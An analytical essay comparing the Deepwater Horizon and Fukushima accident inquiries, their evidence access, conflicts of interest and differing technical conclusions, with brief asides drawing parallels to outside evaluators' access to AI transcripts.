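BP operated the Macondo well, about 50 miles off Louisiana in some 5,000 feet of water, and hired Transocean's rig to drill it. On 20 April the crew was closing the well temporarily so that another facility could extract the oil later. Halliburton had pumped cement into the bottom to keep oil and gas out. BP and Transocean staff misread pressure tests and believed the cement had sealed the well, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014). The crew then removed much of the heavy drilling mud that was holding the oil and gas down.

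The last remaining barrier was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and rams about 57 feet tall that Cameron had built. Its annular preventers and pipe rams could close around the drill pipe and seal the space outside it. Its blind shear ram was meant to cut through the pipe "like a massive metal scissors" (National Academies, *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout*, 2012) and then seal the whole well, but it failed to do so. Eleven people died, the rig sank two days later, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

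### The six inquiries

| Inquiry | Sponsor | Powers | Access to physical evidence | Published | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP | BP | Over its own staff and records only | Early tests of the blowout preventer's control pods | September 2010 | A chain of failures involving several companies |
| Presidential commission and its chief counsel | The US president | No subpoena power | Tests of cement similar to Macondo's | January and February 2011 | Mistakes and poor management at BP, Halliburton and Transocean; weak regulation |
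| Transocean | Transocean | Over its own staff and records only | Results of every round of tests on the blowout preventer | June 2011 | BP's decisions about the well |
| Joint investigation | Coast Guard and Interior Department | Subpoenas and public hearings | Custody of the blowout preventer | April and September 2011 | Failed cement; safety violations by BP, Transocean and Halliburton |
| National Academy of Engineering | Interior Department | None | Relied on other bodies' tests | December 2011 | Going ahead despite signs that the cement had failed; a blowout preventer unsuited to the conditions |
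| Chemical Safety Board (CSB) | Independent federal agency, at a House committee's request | Subpoenas, which Transocean fought in court | Observer at one round of tests, excluded from the next; later obtained the data | June 2014 and April 2016 | Buckled pipe, faulty emergency controls, poor management of critical equipment |

No inquiry had everything it needed. The joint investigation was in the strongest position because it had the blowout preventer and testimony from more than 80 witnesses and experts, as Riviera Maritime Media's *Deepwater Horizon Joint Investigation Team releases final report* notes. But the Interior Department bureau that helped run it had regulated the rig's safety under an earlier name. When the National Academies committee wrote its interim letter, it had not been able to examine the blowout preventer or interview anyone from Cameron or Transocean.

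The commission's chief counsel investigated why the cement failed. He found that some Halliburton staff knew of potential problems with the cement and did not tell BP, and that BP's procedures did not require it to identify all the cementing risks. He could not establish exactly how the cement failed because too little data was available. Halliburton also gave him no documents or testimony showing whether its staff had broken company rules.

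The CSB considered the commission's work on the cement thorough enough, so it concentrated on the blowout preventer. Because the CSB reported later, it could see which question earlier inquiries had left open.

### BP's and Transocean's rival reports

BP published its *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010) on 8 September, four days after a salvage vessel raised the blowout preventer from the seabed. BP had therefore finished its analysis before anyone could take the device apart, and the report includes a section on work that BP's team had been unable to do. The report describes a sequence of failures by several companies. Three of its main analyses cover how oil and gas entered the well undetected, how they ignited on the rig, and why the blowout preventer did not seal the well. All three at least partly concern Transocean's crew or equipment.

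Transocean (2011) attributed the blowout to a series of interrelated decisions about the well's design, construction and temporary abandonment. BP made many of them in the two weeks before the blowout, according to Offshore Engineer's *Transocean's Macondo report pins blame on BP*. gCaptain reports that Transocean explained the decisions by BP's fear that pumping in mud and cement at too high a pressure would fracture the rock that held the oil. Transocean also concluded that BP had failed to assess, manage and communicate the risk properly.

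The blowout had causes at every stage, from the design of the well to the last valve, so each company could report accurately and still reach these conclusions by focusing mostly on the stages the other controlled. Both had a great deal of money at stake. *Transocean*, an Associated Press story (Weber, 2011), noted that Transocean's report did much to support the company's case in pending lawsuits and over expected fines. Bill Ambrose, who led Transocean's inquiry, introduced himself to a House committee four months later as managing director of the company's North America division (Ambrose, 2011, in *Oversight Hearing on the BOEMRE/U.S. Coast Guard Joint Investigation Team Report*).

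The joint investigation, which had less reason to favour either company, found that BP, Transocean and Halliburton had all violated federal safety regulations, according to Offshore Engineer's *Macondo report draws mixed response*. This finding is consistent with most of what the two companies wrote about each other, but it contradicts the impression a reader would get from either company's report alone.

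Companies with opposing interests can correct each other's statements, as they do in the NTSB's party system. Soon after the accident, Transocean said it had no reason to doubt that the blowout preventer was fully operational. Cameron then told congressional investigators that the device had a leak in an important hydraulic system and a wrongly configured ram. But rival companies have little reason to look for a cause that embarrasses neither of them, and the CSB's eventual explanation for the buckled pipe was largely of that kind.

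### DNV's explanation of the buckled pipe

The joint investigation hired Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian engineering firm, to examine the device. In Det Norske Veritas' *Forensic Examination of Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer* (2011), the engineers concluded that the blind shear ram had closed on a pipe that was bent out of position. They reconstructed the failure in four steps:

1. Force from the well pushed a tool joint, a thick section where two lengths of pipe screw together, up against the closed upper annular preventer. The pipe could rise no further.
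2. Lower down, a closed pipe ram stopped the pipe from moving sideways but let it slide up and down.
3. The flowing well kept pushing upwards, so the pipe bowed between these two points until it touched the wall of the bore, just above the blind shear ram.
4. When the blind shear ram closed, part of the pipe lay outside its blades. The pipe jammed between the two halves of the ram and held them apart.

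DNV thought the ram had most likely closed on the morning of 22 April, when a remotely operated vehicle cut a pin to trigger a backup system. But DNV could not rule out that an automatic system had closed the ram on the night of the explosion.

The fourth step is the best supported. DNV recovered eight pieces of drill pipe, matched their cut ends and compared the damage with laser scans of the ram. Part of DNV's computer model later turned out to be wrong because Cameron, the manufacturer, had supplied a drawing of half of the ram that did not match the part on the Deepwater Horizon. Cameron sent a corrected drawing on 31 March 2011, eleven days after the date of DNV's report. In an addendum to *Forensic Examination of Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer*, DNV's lead investigators, Kenney, Levett and Thompson (2011), reran the model with this and other changes, and the ram stalled 2.8 inches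 from closing instead of 2 inches. They kept their conclusion because it rested on the damaged metal and not on the model. Had they relied on the model alone, Cameron's mistake could have undermined the whole examination.

The third step, why the pipe bowed, was much less certain. DNV found nothing in the published literature on how drill pipe buckles when a crew loses control of a well. In the addendum, DNV changed "forces from the flow of the well" to the vaguer "forces from the blowout", and called this the most likely scenario. It rejected both pressure inside the pipe and debris as causes, and thought it unlikely that the drifting rig had bent the pipe.

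### The CSB's different mechanism

Three years later, the CSB concluded that pressure inside the pipe had most likely buckled it. The mechanism, which engineers call effective compression, depends on the fact that no pipe is perfectly straight. Where a pipe curves slightly, the wall on the outside of the curve is a little longer than the wall on the inside, so it has a larger area. Pressure inside the pipe therefore exerts more force on the longer wall and bends the pipe further. If the pressure inside exceeds the pressure outside by enough, the pipe buckles, even if nothing is pushing on its ends.

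The crew probably created these conditions by correctly trying to seal the well. At 21:47, two minutes before the first explosion, a pipe ram closed and briefly stopped the flow. Pressure from the well could still travel up inside the drill pipe. Above the ram, the only pressure outside the pipe came from fluid in the riser, the large tube that led up to the rig. That pressure was falling as mud and gas spilled onto the deck. The CSB's model showed that the difference between the pressures inside and outside the pipe would have buckled it.

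The CSB also calculated that the force of flowing fluid could not have buckled the pipe by itself. Kenney and colleagues describe the buckling as elastic, meaning that the pipe straightens once the force is gone. So if the ram closed on the night of 20 April, while the well was shut in, something other than flow must have been holding the pipe out of position. DNV's revised wording, "forces from the blowout", could include pressure, but DNV had specifically dismissed pressure inside the pipe.

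### Two wiring faults and two batteries

To show that the blind shear ram closed that night, the CSB had to explain how the ram's emergency controls had worked. An automatic system called the deadman was supposed to close the ram if the blowout preventer lost power, communications and hydraulic supply from the rig. Either of two control pods, blue and yellow, could carry out the sequence, but both were defective.

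| Pod | Wiring fault | Battery fault | Likely result on 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Missing or disconnected wires signalled, wrongly, that the rig had stopped supplying power and communications | The pod ran on its 27-volt battery until the battery was flat | Could not close the ram |
| Yellow | Two coils in a critical valve, meant to work together, opposed each other | A weak 9-volt battery left one coil without a command to switch on | The other coil opened the valve, and the ram closed |

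In the yellow pod, the dead battery cancelled out the wiring fault. With two good batteries, the coils would have worked against each other and the valve would probably have stayed shut.

DNV's own tests of that valve had given inconsistent results. A second round of testing in 2011 showed that the switches on the test equipment had powered both coils when the testers meant to power one, and one when they meant to power both. After investigators corrected for this, the results showed that the valve always opened when only one coil had power and, with one exception, stayed shut when both did. In September 2012 the CSB miswired a similar valve in the same way and cut the power to one coil partway through, and the valve opened.

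The evidence about the battery is the weakest part of this account. The battery failed in a test on land at about 21°C, months after the accident. The CSB argues that it would have performed even worse in the cold water at the seabed, but the battery also had those extra months to run down. The CSB therefore describes the closure on 20 April as likely, not certain.

### New data and a better reading of old data

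The CSB's lead investigator, Cheryl MacKenzie, attributed its new conclusions to a full set of test data that other organisations did not have when they completed their reports (U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed*, 2014). This explains the findings on wiring and timing well. The joint investigation and the National Academy of Engineering published their final reports after the second round of testing had ended, but the results were not public. Transocean had the results and also concluded that the deadman had worked on 20 April. But it claimed that the blue pod's battery went flat afterwards, which would have reflected better on its maintenance, and the CSB rejected that claim.

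The new mechanism depended much less on new data. DNV already knew from the rig's records that pressure in the pipe had jumped from 1,200 to 5,730 pounds per square inch when the pipe ram closed. It ruled out internal pressure because it assumed that pressure could bend a pipe only if one wall was much thinner than the other, and the recovered pipe had even walls. The CSB's mechanism requires only that the pipe be slightly curved. Engineers had understood effective compression in pipelines and well casings for decades, and the CSB cites a 1962 paper on it.

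Stress Engineering Services, a contractor to Transocean, had already suggested effective compression at Macondo in work that Transocean printed as an appendix to its 2011 report. Transocean did not use the idea in its own explanation. The National Academy of Engineering noticed that the contractor's results differed from Transocean's but did not recognise what the difference meant. Self-interest does not obviously explain Transocean's omission, because its crew's reputation would have benefited from evidence that they had responded correctly and that this had led to a hidden hazard. A competent company inquiry can produce the right analysis without seeing its importance, and independent experts who read the analysis can miss its importance too.

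The CSB exaggerated how much its findings differed from earlier work. In its press release, it stated that other investigators had assumed the pipe buckled days after the blowout, and news outlets repeated this. But DNV had written that the pipe most likely buckled from the moment the well began to flow. DNV had dated the closing of the ram, not the buckling, to 22 April.

The CSB's mechanism is better supported than DNV's, because it accounts for the period when the well was shut in and DNV's reason for excluding internal pressure was mistaken. But it is still a conclusion from modelling. A rival theory is that the pipe bent after the explosion under the weight of the pipe above it. This would require the closed pipe ram to grip hard enough to hold about 178,000 pounds, but informal reports from the field suggest a grip of 10,000 to 30,000 pounds. The CSB asked BP and Cameron for data that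 could have settled the matter, and neither supplied it.

### What the explanations meant for other rigs

DNV's account suggested that blowout preventers might fail once a crew had lost control of a well. DNV recommended that the industry study whether shear rams could cut a pipe in any position, and whether the order in which crews closed a preventer's parts could push the pipe off-centre.

If the CSB is right, the danger begins earlier, because a pipe could buckle after a crew had shut in the well and everything appeared safe. The crew would be unlikely to notice, and careful maintenance would not prevent the buckling. A CSB official said that a different sequence of opening and closing the rams might have prevented the disaster, according to Fort Worth Business Press' *New report on BP oil spill points to faulty blowout preventer procedures*. A ram that could cut an off-centre pipe would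 help under either explanation, but crews would only know to avoid creating a large pressure difference if they had heard the CSB's explanation.

The wiring findings had a more immediate use in improving tests of the deadman. In 2010 neither US regulations nor the industry's recommended practices required such tests. Regulators and industry bodies later called for them, but the CSB warned that a basic test could still miss the faults found at Macondo. In DNV's tests, the failure of its battery had allowed the yellow pod to pass three times, the first time after a delay. A useful test would have to check each redundant part separately, and the CSB recommended that the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body that sets technical standards, add this requirement to its standard for blowout preventers.

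### The dispute over testing the device

The Deepwater Horizon inquiries had to share a single blowout preventer, whereas any number of investigators can study copies of the same AI transcript. The joint investigation decided who could be near the blowout preventer. A technical working group reviewed DNV's test plans. Its members represented BP, Transocean, Cameron, the Justice Department, the CSB and people suing the companies. Oil & Gas Journal's *Agencies discuss access to Deepwater Horizon BOP* reports that the CSB asked for two seats and the joint investigation allotted it one.

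In December 2010 the CSB demanded that testing of the blowout preventer stop until Transocean and Cameron staff no longer had a hands-on role. Its chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, wrote that the companies' involvement had "seriously undermined the credibility of the testing", quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Investigators* (2010). A Transocean supervisor who had worked on the rig before the explosion handled equipment on the blowout preventer during the tests, according to a Houston Chronicle story summarised in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Conflict of Interest Questions Raised in Blowout Preventer Testing* (2010). The CSB also complained that its own staff had been kept out of tests that several company representatives attended.

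DNV stopped using a Transocean supervisor as a consultant, but the Interior Department's bureau maintained that the companies had otherwise provided their expertise appropriately (Lincoln Daily News, 2010). The Hindu reported that company staff could watch and advise while DNV did the testing. Their knowledge of the equipment was useful, as a manufacturer's is in a crash investigation. But the NTSB would probably have advised Transocean not to send the supervisor, and the CSB was right on that narrow point. DNV could have asked him how the equipment worked without letting him touch it.

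The more consequential disagreement was over when to stop testing. DNV finished on 4 March 2011. The CSB wanted further tests of the control pods, but the two agencies in charge thought enough testing had been done, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Safety Board Objects to Shutdown of Gulf Rig Tests*. DNV's report then recommended much the same work as the CSB, including opening the pods' sealed electronics and taking the suspect valve apart.

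The second round of testing went ahead because BP asked a court for access to the blowout preventer. BP also paid for the testing, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB)'s *Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failure Analysis Report*. BP had a good reason to look for faults in equipment that Transocean maintained, and the testing found the miswiring. But the court excluded the CSB and barred DNV from interpreting the results or writing a report on them. The companies could use the findings in their lawsuits, but other rig operators and the public did not see them until the CSB obtained and published them in 2014.

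### Transocean's challenge to the CSB

Transocean also argued that the CSB had no right to investigate the accident. Reuters described this as an attempt to stop a "seventh U.S. body" from examining it (Society of Environmental Journalists' *Transocean Tries To Stop Another Horizon Probe*, 2011). The CSB may investigate accidental releases into the air from a "stationary source", but not marine oil spills that the NTSB is authorised to investigate. Transocean maintained that a floating rig is a vessel, so not stationary, and that the accident was a marine oil spill.

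The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in *United States of America vs. Transocean Deepwater Drilling Inc* (2013), rejected both arguments. It found that the CSB was investigating the gas release and explosion that came before the spill. The NTSB had no authority over the accident because the rig was far outside US territorial waters, flew the flag of the Marshall Islands and was drilling, not transporting anything. If Transocean had won, neither of the two independent federal accident boards could have investigated.

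An appeals court agreed by two votes to one. Reavley (2014), writing for the majority in *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated*, noted that the rig's thrusters existed solely to keep it in place over the well. The dissenting judge, in *United States v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling Inc*, objected that the CSB had never investigated an offshore oil spill in its first twenty years and that Congress had not authorized it to do so.

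| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2010 to April 2011 | The CSB issues five subpoenas |
| October 2011 | Transocean states that it will not comply |
| March 2013 | The district court orders it to comply |
| July 2013 | The appeals court refuses to suspend the order |
| September 2014 | The appeals court upholds the CSB's authority |
| Early 2015 | The full appeals court declines, by nine votes to six, to rehear the case |

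Transocean lost at every stage but still delayed full compliance for more than two years. The nine-to-six vote suggests that its position was not frivolous (Metroforensics, 2015). Congress had written the CSB's powers with chemical plants in mind, and the company could exploit the uncertainty about whether those powers covered a drilling rig.

The court case explains only part of the CSB's delay. The second round of tests ended in 2011 and the CSB tested its own valve in 2012, but it did not publish its technical findings until June 2014. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the volume on human factors and safety culture, appeared almost exactly six years after the accident, along with a volume on regulation.

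The long wait brought new evidence. According to Oil IT Journal's *More on Macondo*, rig workers who had earlier invoked their right against self-incrimination had by then testified. But the offshore regulator proposed new well control rules in April 2015, a year before the CSB published its volume on how to regulate drilling.

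## Fukushima and the operator that controlled the site

Most of the evidence from the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant stayed inside wrecked, radioactive buildings that belonged to the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, by contrast, federal agencies took custody of the most important piece of evidence.

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, and diesel generators started to keep them cool. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the site and knocked out nearly all the remaining power. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 overheated, explosions wrecked three reactor buildings, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

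### The four inquiries

| Inquiry | Who appointed it | Legal powers | Interviews | TEPCO's cooperation | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEPCO, final report June 2012 | TEPCO | Over its own staff and records only | About 600, all employees | Full | Nobody could have anticipated a tsunami of this size |
| Government committee, July 2012 | Prime Minister Naoto Kan | None, though the Cabinet told everyone to cooperate | Almost 800 | TEPCO staff gave interviews | The tsunami disabled the plant; TEPCO and the regulators had not prepared for a severe accident |
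| Parliamentary commission (NAIIC), July 2012 | Japan's parliament, the Diet, under a special law | Could ask the Diet to use its powers to obtain evidence | 1,167 | Staff testified, but an official misinformed the commission about Unit 1 | A man-made disaster, caused by collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO |
| Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation, February 2012 | A new private think tank | None | About 300 | Top executives refused interviews and documents | A man-made disaster; a belief that severe accidents could not happen in Japan had left the plant unprepared |

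*Lessons From Fukushima* (Lukner and Sakaki, 2013) reports that each inquiry's founders expected the others to be biased. Prime Minister Naoto Kan had managed the emergency himself, and he appointed the government committee that would judge his response. The opposition Liberal Democratic Party had promoted the construction of every reactor in Japan while in power. It feared that Kan's committee would blame past governments, so it pushed for a commission under the Diet instead. Yoichi Funabashi, a former newspaper editor, trusted neither the government nor the Diet to investigate properly, so his foundation ran its own inquiry. The foundation refused donations from anyone directly involved in the accident and decided against working with a university, because power companies fund so many of them.

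TEPCO hired seven outside experts to verify its own inquiry. Their chairman, Genki Yagawa, attended none of the hundreds of staff interviews and hadn't seen the recording of a teleconference central to one of the main disputes about the emergency. He conceded that the panel had no authority over TEPCO, and said the company's staff "are not the kind of people who lie". His main contribution was to advise TEPCO to tone down its criticism of Kan and not to contradict the government committee openly. The panel did not provide real outside review, and it probably made TEPCO's report less candid.

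### The dispute over Unit 1

The inquiries disagreed about whether the earthquake had damaged safety equipment in Unit 1, the oldest reactor, before the tsunami arrived. If it had, Japan would need stricter earthquake standards for all its nuclear plants, and reactors that had stopped after the accident would take longer to restart. TEPCO also had a reason to prefer the tsunami explanation, because a tsunami was easier to call unforeseeable.

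TEPCO concluded that the important safety equipment had kept working through the earthquake. The government committee thought the tsunami had most likely done the damage, and pointed out that the diesel generators had started normally and stopped only when the water came. It did not rule out a very small leak of cooling water from the reactor. The private inquiry called earthquake damage "unlikely". Neither the committee nor the private inquiry could inspect the equipment, and both wanted more work on the question.

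The parliamentary commission disagreed. In NAIIC's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), it set out six reasons for further investigation:

1. The strongest shaking came after the reactor shut down, and TEPCO had not carried out the reinforcement that newer earthquake guidelines required.
2. A small crack in a pipe would not have shown up in the records of pressure and water level, but over ten hours it could have drained tens of tons of water and damaged the core.
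3. One of Unit 1's two emergency power systems, system A, seemed to have failed before the tsunami reached it.
4. Workers on the fourth floor of the reactor building saw water leaking just after the earthquake. The floor holds the tanks and pipes of the isolation condensers, which cool the reactor without needing power by turning its steam back into water.
5. Operators switched the condensers off 11 minutes after they started. TEPCO's explanation was that the reactor was cooling faster than the manual allowed, but the operators told the commission that they were checking for a leak.
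6. Nobody at Unit 1 heard its pressure relief valve open. If the valve never opened, a leak might have been letting the pressure out.

The commission was inconsistent about how much this proved, describing earthquake damage as a possibility in one passage and concluding in another that the earthquake, as well as the tsunami, damaged Unit 1. None of the six points supports that conclusion, since each is either circumstantial or has another plausible explanation.

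Three inquiries favoured the tsunami as the cause and only the commission did not, but the three had less separate evidence than this count suggests. TEPCO's executives would not talk to the private inquiry, so it took much of its technical account from the government committee's interim report. The private inquiry was stronger on the crisis response, and a ten-year follow-up, International House of Japan (2022), calls it "a crisis investigation rather than an accident investigation". The government committee and TEPCO also made the same timing mistake. Both used 15:27 and 15:35 as the arrival times of the two tsunami waves, but TEPCO had taken these from a gauge 1.5 kilometres offshore. The commission noticed that the waves must have reached the plant later.

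### The cancelled inspection

Mitsuhiko Tanaka, a former reactor designer, led the commission's work on the causes of the accident. He planned to visit the plant on 5 and 6 March 2012 to find out where the water on the fourth floor had come from and whether the condensers' pipes were damaged.

On the evening of 28 February, Toshimitsu Tamai, the head of TEPCO's corporate planning department, came to see Tanaka. Hideaki Kimura's news report *TEPCO misled Diet panel, averted quake-damage inspection at Fukushima plant* describes the meeting from an audio recording. Tamai said that the fourth floor had no lighting and that anyone who got lost there could panic and wander into dangerously high radiation. Nobody had asked him about visibility, according to Asahi Shimbun's *TEPCO botches apology for misleading Diet investigatory panel*. He showed Tanaka pictures of a modestly lit fourth floor, but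 said they were taken before TEPCO covered the building to contain radioactive material. He also asked Tanaka to decide that day, and Tanaka gave up the visit.

The fourth floor was not dark, because the cover let in 10% to 16% of the sunlight and powerful mercury lamps had hung from its ceiling since October 2011. TEPCO had shot the footage four days after installing the cover. The radiation was dangerous, and Tanaka's team knew it. CNIC, an anti-nuclear group with a member who assisted the team, writes that the team had expected to be able to stay only briefly.

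The truth came out after the commission had published its report and disbanded. In October 2012, Tanaka and others found the pictures on TEPCO's website with the correct date. In January 2013, the Asahi Shimbun learned about the lamps while checking an article about the cover in a construction magazine. It published the story on 7 February, and Tanaka asked the heads of both houses of the Diet to investigate.

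TEPCO admitted that the information was wrong but denied any intention to mislead. Its president blamed Tamai alone, according to Asahi Shimbun's *TEPCO president blames one official for misleading Fukushima investigative panel*. TEPCO then commissioned three lawyers, who concluded in March that Tamai had "misunderstood" conditions in the building, as The Japan Times' *Tepco's misstatements in probe unintentional* (2013) reports. They reasoned that he would not have told a lie that the inspectors would discover as soon as they arrived. Kimura, in *TEPCO inquiry admits 'misinformation,' but critics demand more*, counters that the inspectors would discover nothing if the lie persuaded them to stay away. All 26 people the lawyers interviewed were TEPCO insiders. The former commission members had offered to talk if the Diet gave permission, but the lawyers never requested it. They also did not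 discuss the recording or Tamai's demand for an immediate decision.

Tamai clearly wanted to prevent the visit. On the recording, he complains that it would set a precedent and that war photographers might start pestering TEPCO to let them in too. He may have believed that the building was dark, but an official who wants an inspection cancelled has little reason to check whether his arguments against it are true. Even an honest mistake would therefore not clear TEPCO of obstructing the inquiry.

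### Why legal power did not prevent it

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), then the main regulator, ignored several requests from the commission for documents about the agency's dealings with power companies. The commission then used its legal power to demand them and obtained some of its most important evidence.

Tanaka cancelled the inspection himself. TEPCO had not refused it, and because Tamai never said that the commission couldn't come, there was no decision to overrule. The power to compel evidence helps little if an investigator has been persuaded not to ask for it. OpenAI's selection of transcripts limited what METR could see in much the same way, without any refusal.

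The commission's team had thought a short visit feasible because of radiation readings and video that TEPCO had published, and according to CNIC they were "quite astonished" to hear about the darkness. They could still have protected the commission better by asking Tamai to put his claims in writing and explain the video, or by taking lamps. But the commission had only about six months for the whole inquiry, the visit was a week away, and Tanaka was responsible for his colleagues' safety. Most people would have hesitated to send a team into a radioactive building against the advice of the company that ran it.

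The commission no longer existed by the time anyone could prove that the information was wrong. The Diet still had the power to investigate, but it left the question of the false information to TEPCO and the question of an inspection to the new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The authority's chairman told a parliamentary committee that he would investigate the false information quickly if the Diet asked. CNIC's *Two Important Mysteries Remain Unresolved* reports that the Diet did not respond to two requests for an inspection of the fourth floor. An investigator's powers should outlast its final report, at least long enough to deal with evidence that someone misled it.

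### The regulator's later analysis

The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which had replaced NISA in September 2012, examined most of the commission's points itself. Its staff went into the buildings, interviewed a witness to the leak and ran new calculations. The authority's *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014) considerably weakens the case for earthquake damage.

| The commission's point | The authority's evidence | How far it settles the point |
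|---|---|---|
| A small leak could have drained tens of tons of water | Pressure in the containment vessel matched a model with no leak; a leak of 0.23 cubic metres an hour would have raised it visibly | Rules out a leak large enough to matter, but not a tiny one |
| Power system A failed before the tsunami | New voltage data, and switchgear with flood marks but no earthquake damage | Flooding is much more likely |
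| The water on the fourth floor did not come from the fuel pool | A duct leads from the pool to a chamber above the place where the witness saw water | Pool water is the best explanation |
| The relief valve may not have worked | Pressure 5.4 hours after the earthquake was close to the level at which the valve opens | The valve probably worked |
| Operators stopped the condensers to check for a leak | None; the authority could not obtain the operators' testimony | Unresolved |

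A leak of 0.23 cubic metres an hour would have released at most 2.3 tons of water in ten hours, about 1% of the reactor's coolant, whereas the commission had suggested tens of tons. The commission was right that the reactor's pressure and water-level records could not rule out a small leak, but it had not tested its theory against the pressure in the surrounding containment vessel.

The power failure took more work to explain. After the commission reported, minute-by-minute voltage readings became available from a recorder at the plant. They showed that system A's switchgear lost power between 15:35:59 and 15:36:59, while the generator that supplied it was still running. The authority estimated that the large wave flooded the area around the building between 15:36:24 and 15:36:41. These periods overlap, so the timing alone cannot show whether the flooding or the power loss came first.

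The switchgear is better evidence. Inspectors who opened the cabinets in 2014 found no burns or broken parts. In system A, the contacts that could disconnect the generator were about 0.7 metres above the floor, and the water had reached about 1 metre. The equivalent contacts in system B were above the waterline, and system B stood further from the entrance the water came through. These differences explain why system A failed first, which the commission had found hard to reconcile with a flood. Some warning flags in system A indicated an electrical fault, but the insulation was intact and other relays that should have reacted to the same fault had not. The authority concluded that shaking had knocked the flags down.

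The authority traced the leak on the fourth floor to the spent fuel pool one floor above. The earthquake made the pool slosh, and water ran down a ventilation duct into a metal chamber near the fourth-floor ceiling. The authority calculated that about 0.8 cubic metres entered the chamber in 80 seconds and that the pressure forced some of it out through gaps between the panels. TEPCO had proposed a similar route in 2013, and CNIC had objected that the worker described water gushing out, not dripping from a duct. The pressure in the chamber explains how water taking that route could gush out.

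Tanaka's inspection could have found the chamber two years earlier. TEPCO therefore probably kept the commission away from evidence that supported TEPCO's own account, and gave its critics good reason to suspect it was hiding a broken pipe.

The authority was not wholly independent of TEPCO either, since the company supplied the voltage readings. But readers don't have to take those readings on trust, because the physical condition of the switchgear points to the same conclusion and the authority published its photographs and measurements.

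It could not determine why the operators had switched off the condensers, because it could not get the commission's interview records. The National Diet Library holds them and refused access, saying that its disclosure rules do not cover documents from parliamentary investigations. Confidentiality may have helped the operators speak freely, but nobody outside the commission can now check what they said. The Diet could have avoided this by deciding in advance which later investigators could see the testimony.

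### A regulator that depended on the industry

The commission's findings about regulation have held up better than its suspicions about the earthquake. The commission described "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and attributed this partly to a lack of expertise. NISA also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

The documents that the commission forced NISA to hand over show how this worked. NISA told power companies that they need not plan for a complete loss of electricity at a plant because it was so unlikely, then asked the companies to write the justification. The request implies that NISA could not assess the risk itself and, because it had already reached its conclusion, that it did not want an honest assessment.

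NISA also let the industry set the pace of safety work. TEPCO was supposed to finish checking its reactors against new earthquake guidelines by June 2009, but privately moved the deadline to January 2016. NISA knew that the plant needed reinforcement but did not insist on it. It accepted the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' method for estimating tsunami heights without checking whether it was valid, although power companies had been improperly involved in choosing it. NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami that reached the level of the site could cut off all its power.

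Two of the other inquiries help explain why the regulators knew so little. The private inquiry found that power companies had far more money and technical knowledge than the agencies overseeing them, and that the civil service preferred generalists to specialists. The government committee gave an example of the consequences. When Kan asked during the emergency whether pumping seawater into Unit 1 could restart the nuclear reaction, neither NISA's deputy head nor the chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission, a second regulatory body, gave him an adequate answer.

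The evidence about officials moving between the regulator and industry is weaker. Science 2.0's *Fukushima report questions US nuclear safety culture* lists such moves among the signs that the industry had captured NISA. The commission's executive summary recommends a strict "no-return rule" for the new regulator's staff, but it does not give the number of officials who had taken industry posts or link any such move to a decision. Testing whether the prospect of a job changes an official's behaviour would require statistical studies of careers. The commission's documents show instead that NISA relied on power companies for technical arguments while it was regulating them.

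A rule about future jobs does not remove that dependence. Fifteen years after the accident, CNIC complained that the Nuclear Regulation Authority was accepting staff on loan from companies it regulates and assigning them to its licensing department. The authority may need their knowledge, but it would be safer to keep them out of decisions about their employers.

### What only the independent inquiries found

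Neither TEPCO's report nor the government committee's examined the industry's close relationship with its regulators. The committee noticed that the regulators lacked staff, knowledge and authority, and recommended a more independent agency, but it did not explain how the old arrangement came about. It had interviewed almost 800 people, so the gap was not due to a shortage of witnesses. The parliamentary commission had explicit instructions to investigate past nuclear policy and how officials had approved it, and it had the power to obtain NISA's records.

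The private inquiry had no such power, but it uncovered damaging evidence about TEPCO. In 2006, one of the company's departments simulated a tsunami larger than the plant was designed for, and senior officials dismissed the result as "academic". The inquiry also described how decades of official reassurance had made it difficult to prepare for an accident, because measures such as evacuation drills might have alarmed the communities that hosted reactors.

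In October 2012, four months after blaming a tsunami it called unforeseeable, TEPCO admitted that it could have prevented the disaster. An internal task force acknowledged that the company had known about necessary safety improvements but feared the political, economic and legal consequences of making them. TEPCO wanted public support for restarting another plant, so it had a reason to appear contrite. But the admission exposed it to blame it had spent more than a year trying to avoid, which makes the independent inquiries' account more credible.

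Independent investigators did not always find against TEPCO. On 15 March 2011, Kan believed that the company wanted to withdraw all its workers from the plant, and he forbade it. The parliamentary commission agreed with TEPCO that this was a misunderstanding, because it found no plan for a full withdrawal and the existing evacuation plan kept an emergency team on site. The government committee and the private inquiry thought that TEPCO's president might have meant a full withdrawal. The commission has the better evidence about what TEPCO had planned, but that plan does not prove that the president told the government clearly that some workers would stay.

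## Dissent within one inquiry at Gander and after Challenger

Japan's four inquiries disagreed partly because they had interviewed different people and seen different records. The nine members of the Canadian board that investigated a 1985 air crash at Gander, Newfoundland, all worked from the same evidence, yet they split five to four over the cause. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a presidential commission agreed on the cause, but one member, the physicist Richard Feynman, had to threaten to withdraw his signature to get his own findings about NASA printed without further cuts.

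### Ice or fire at Gander

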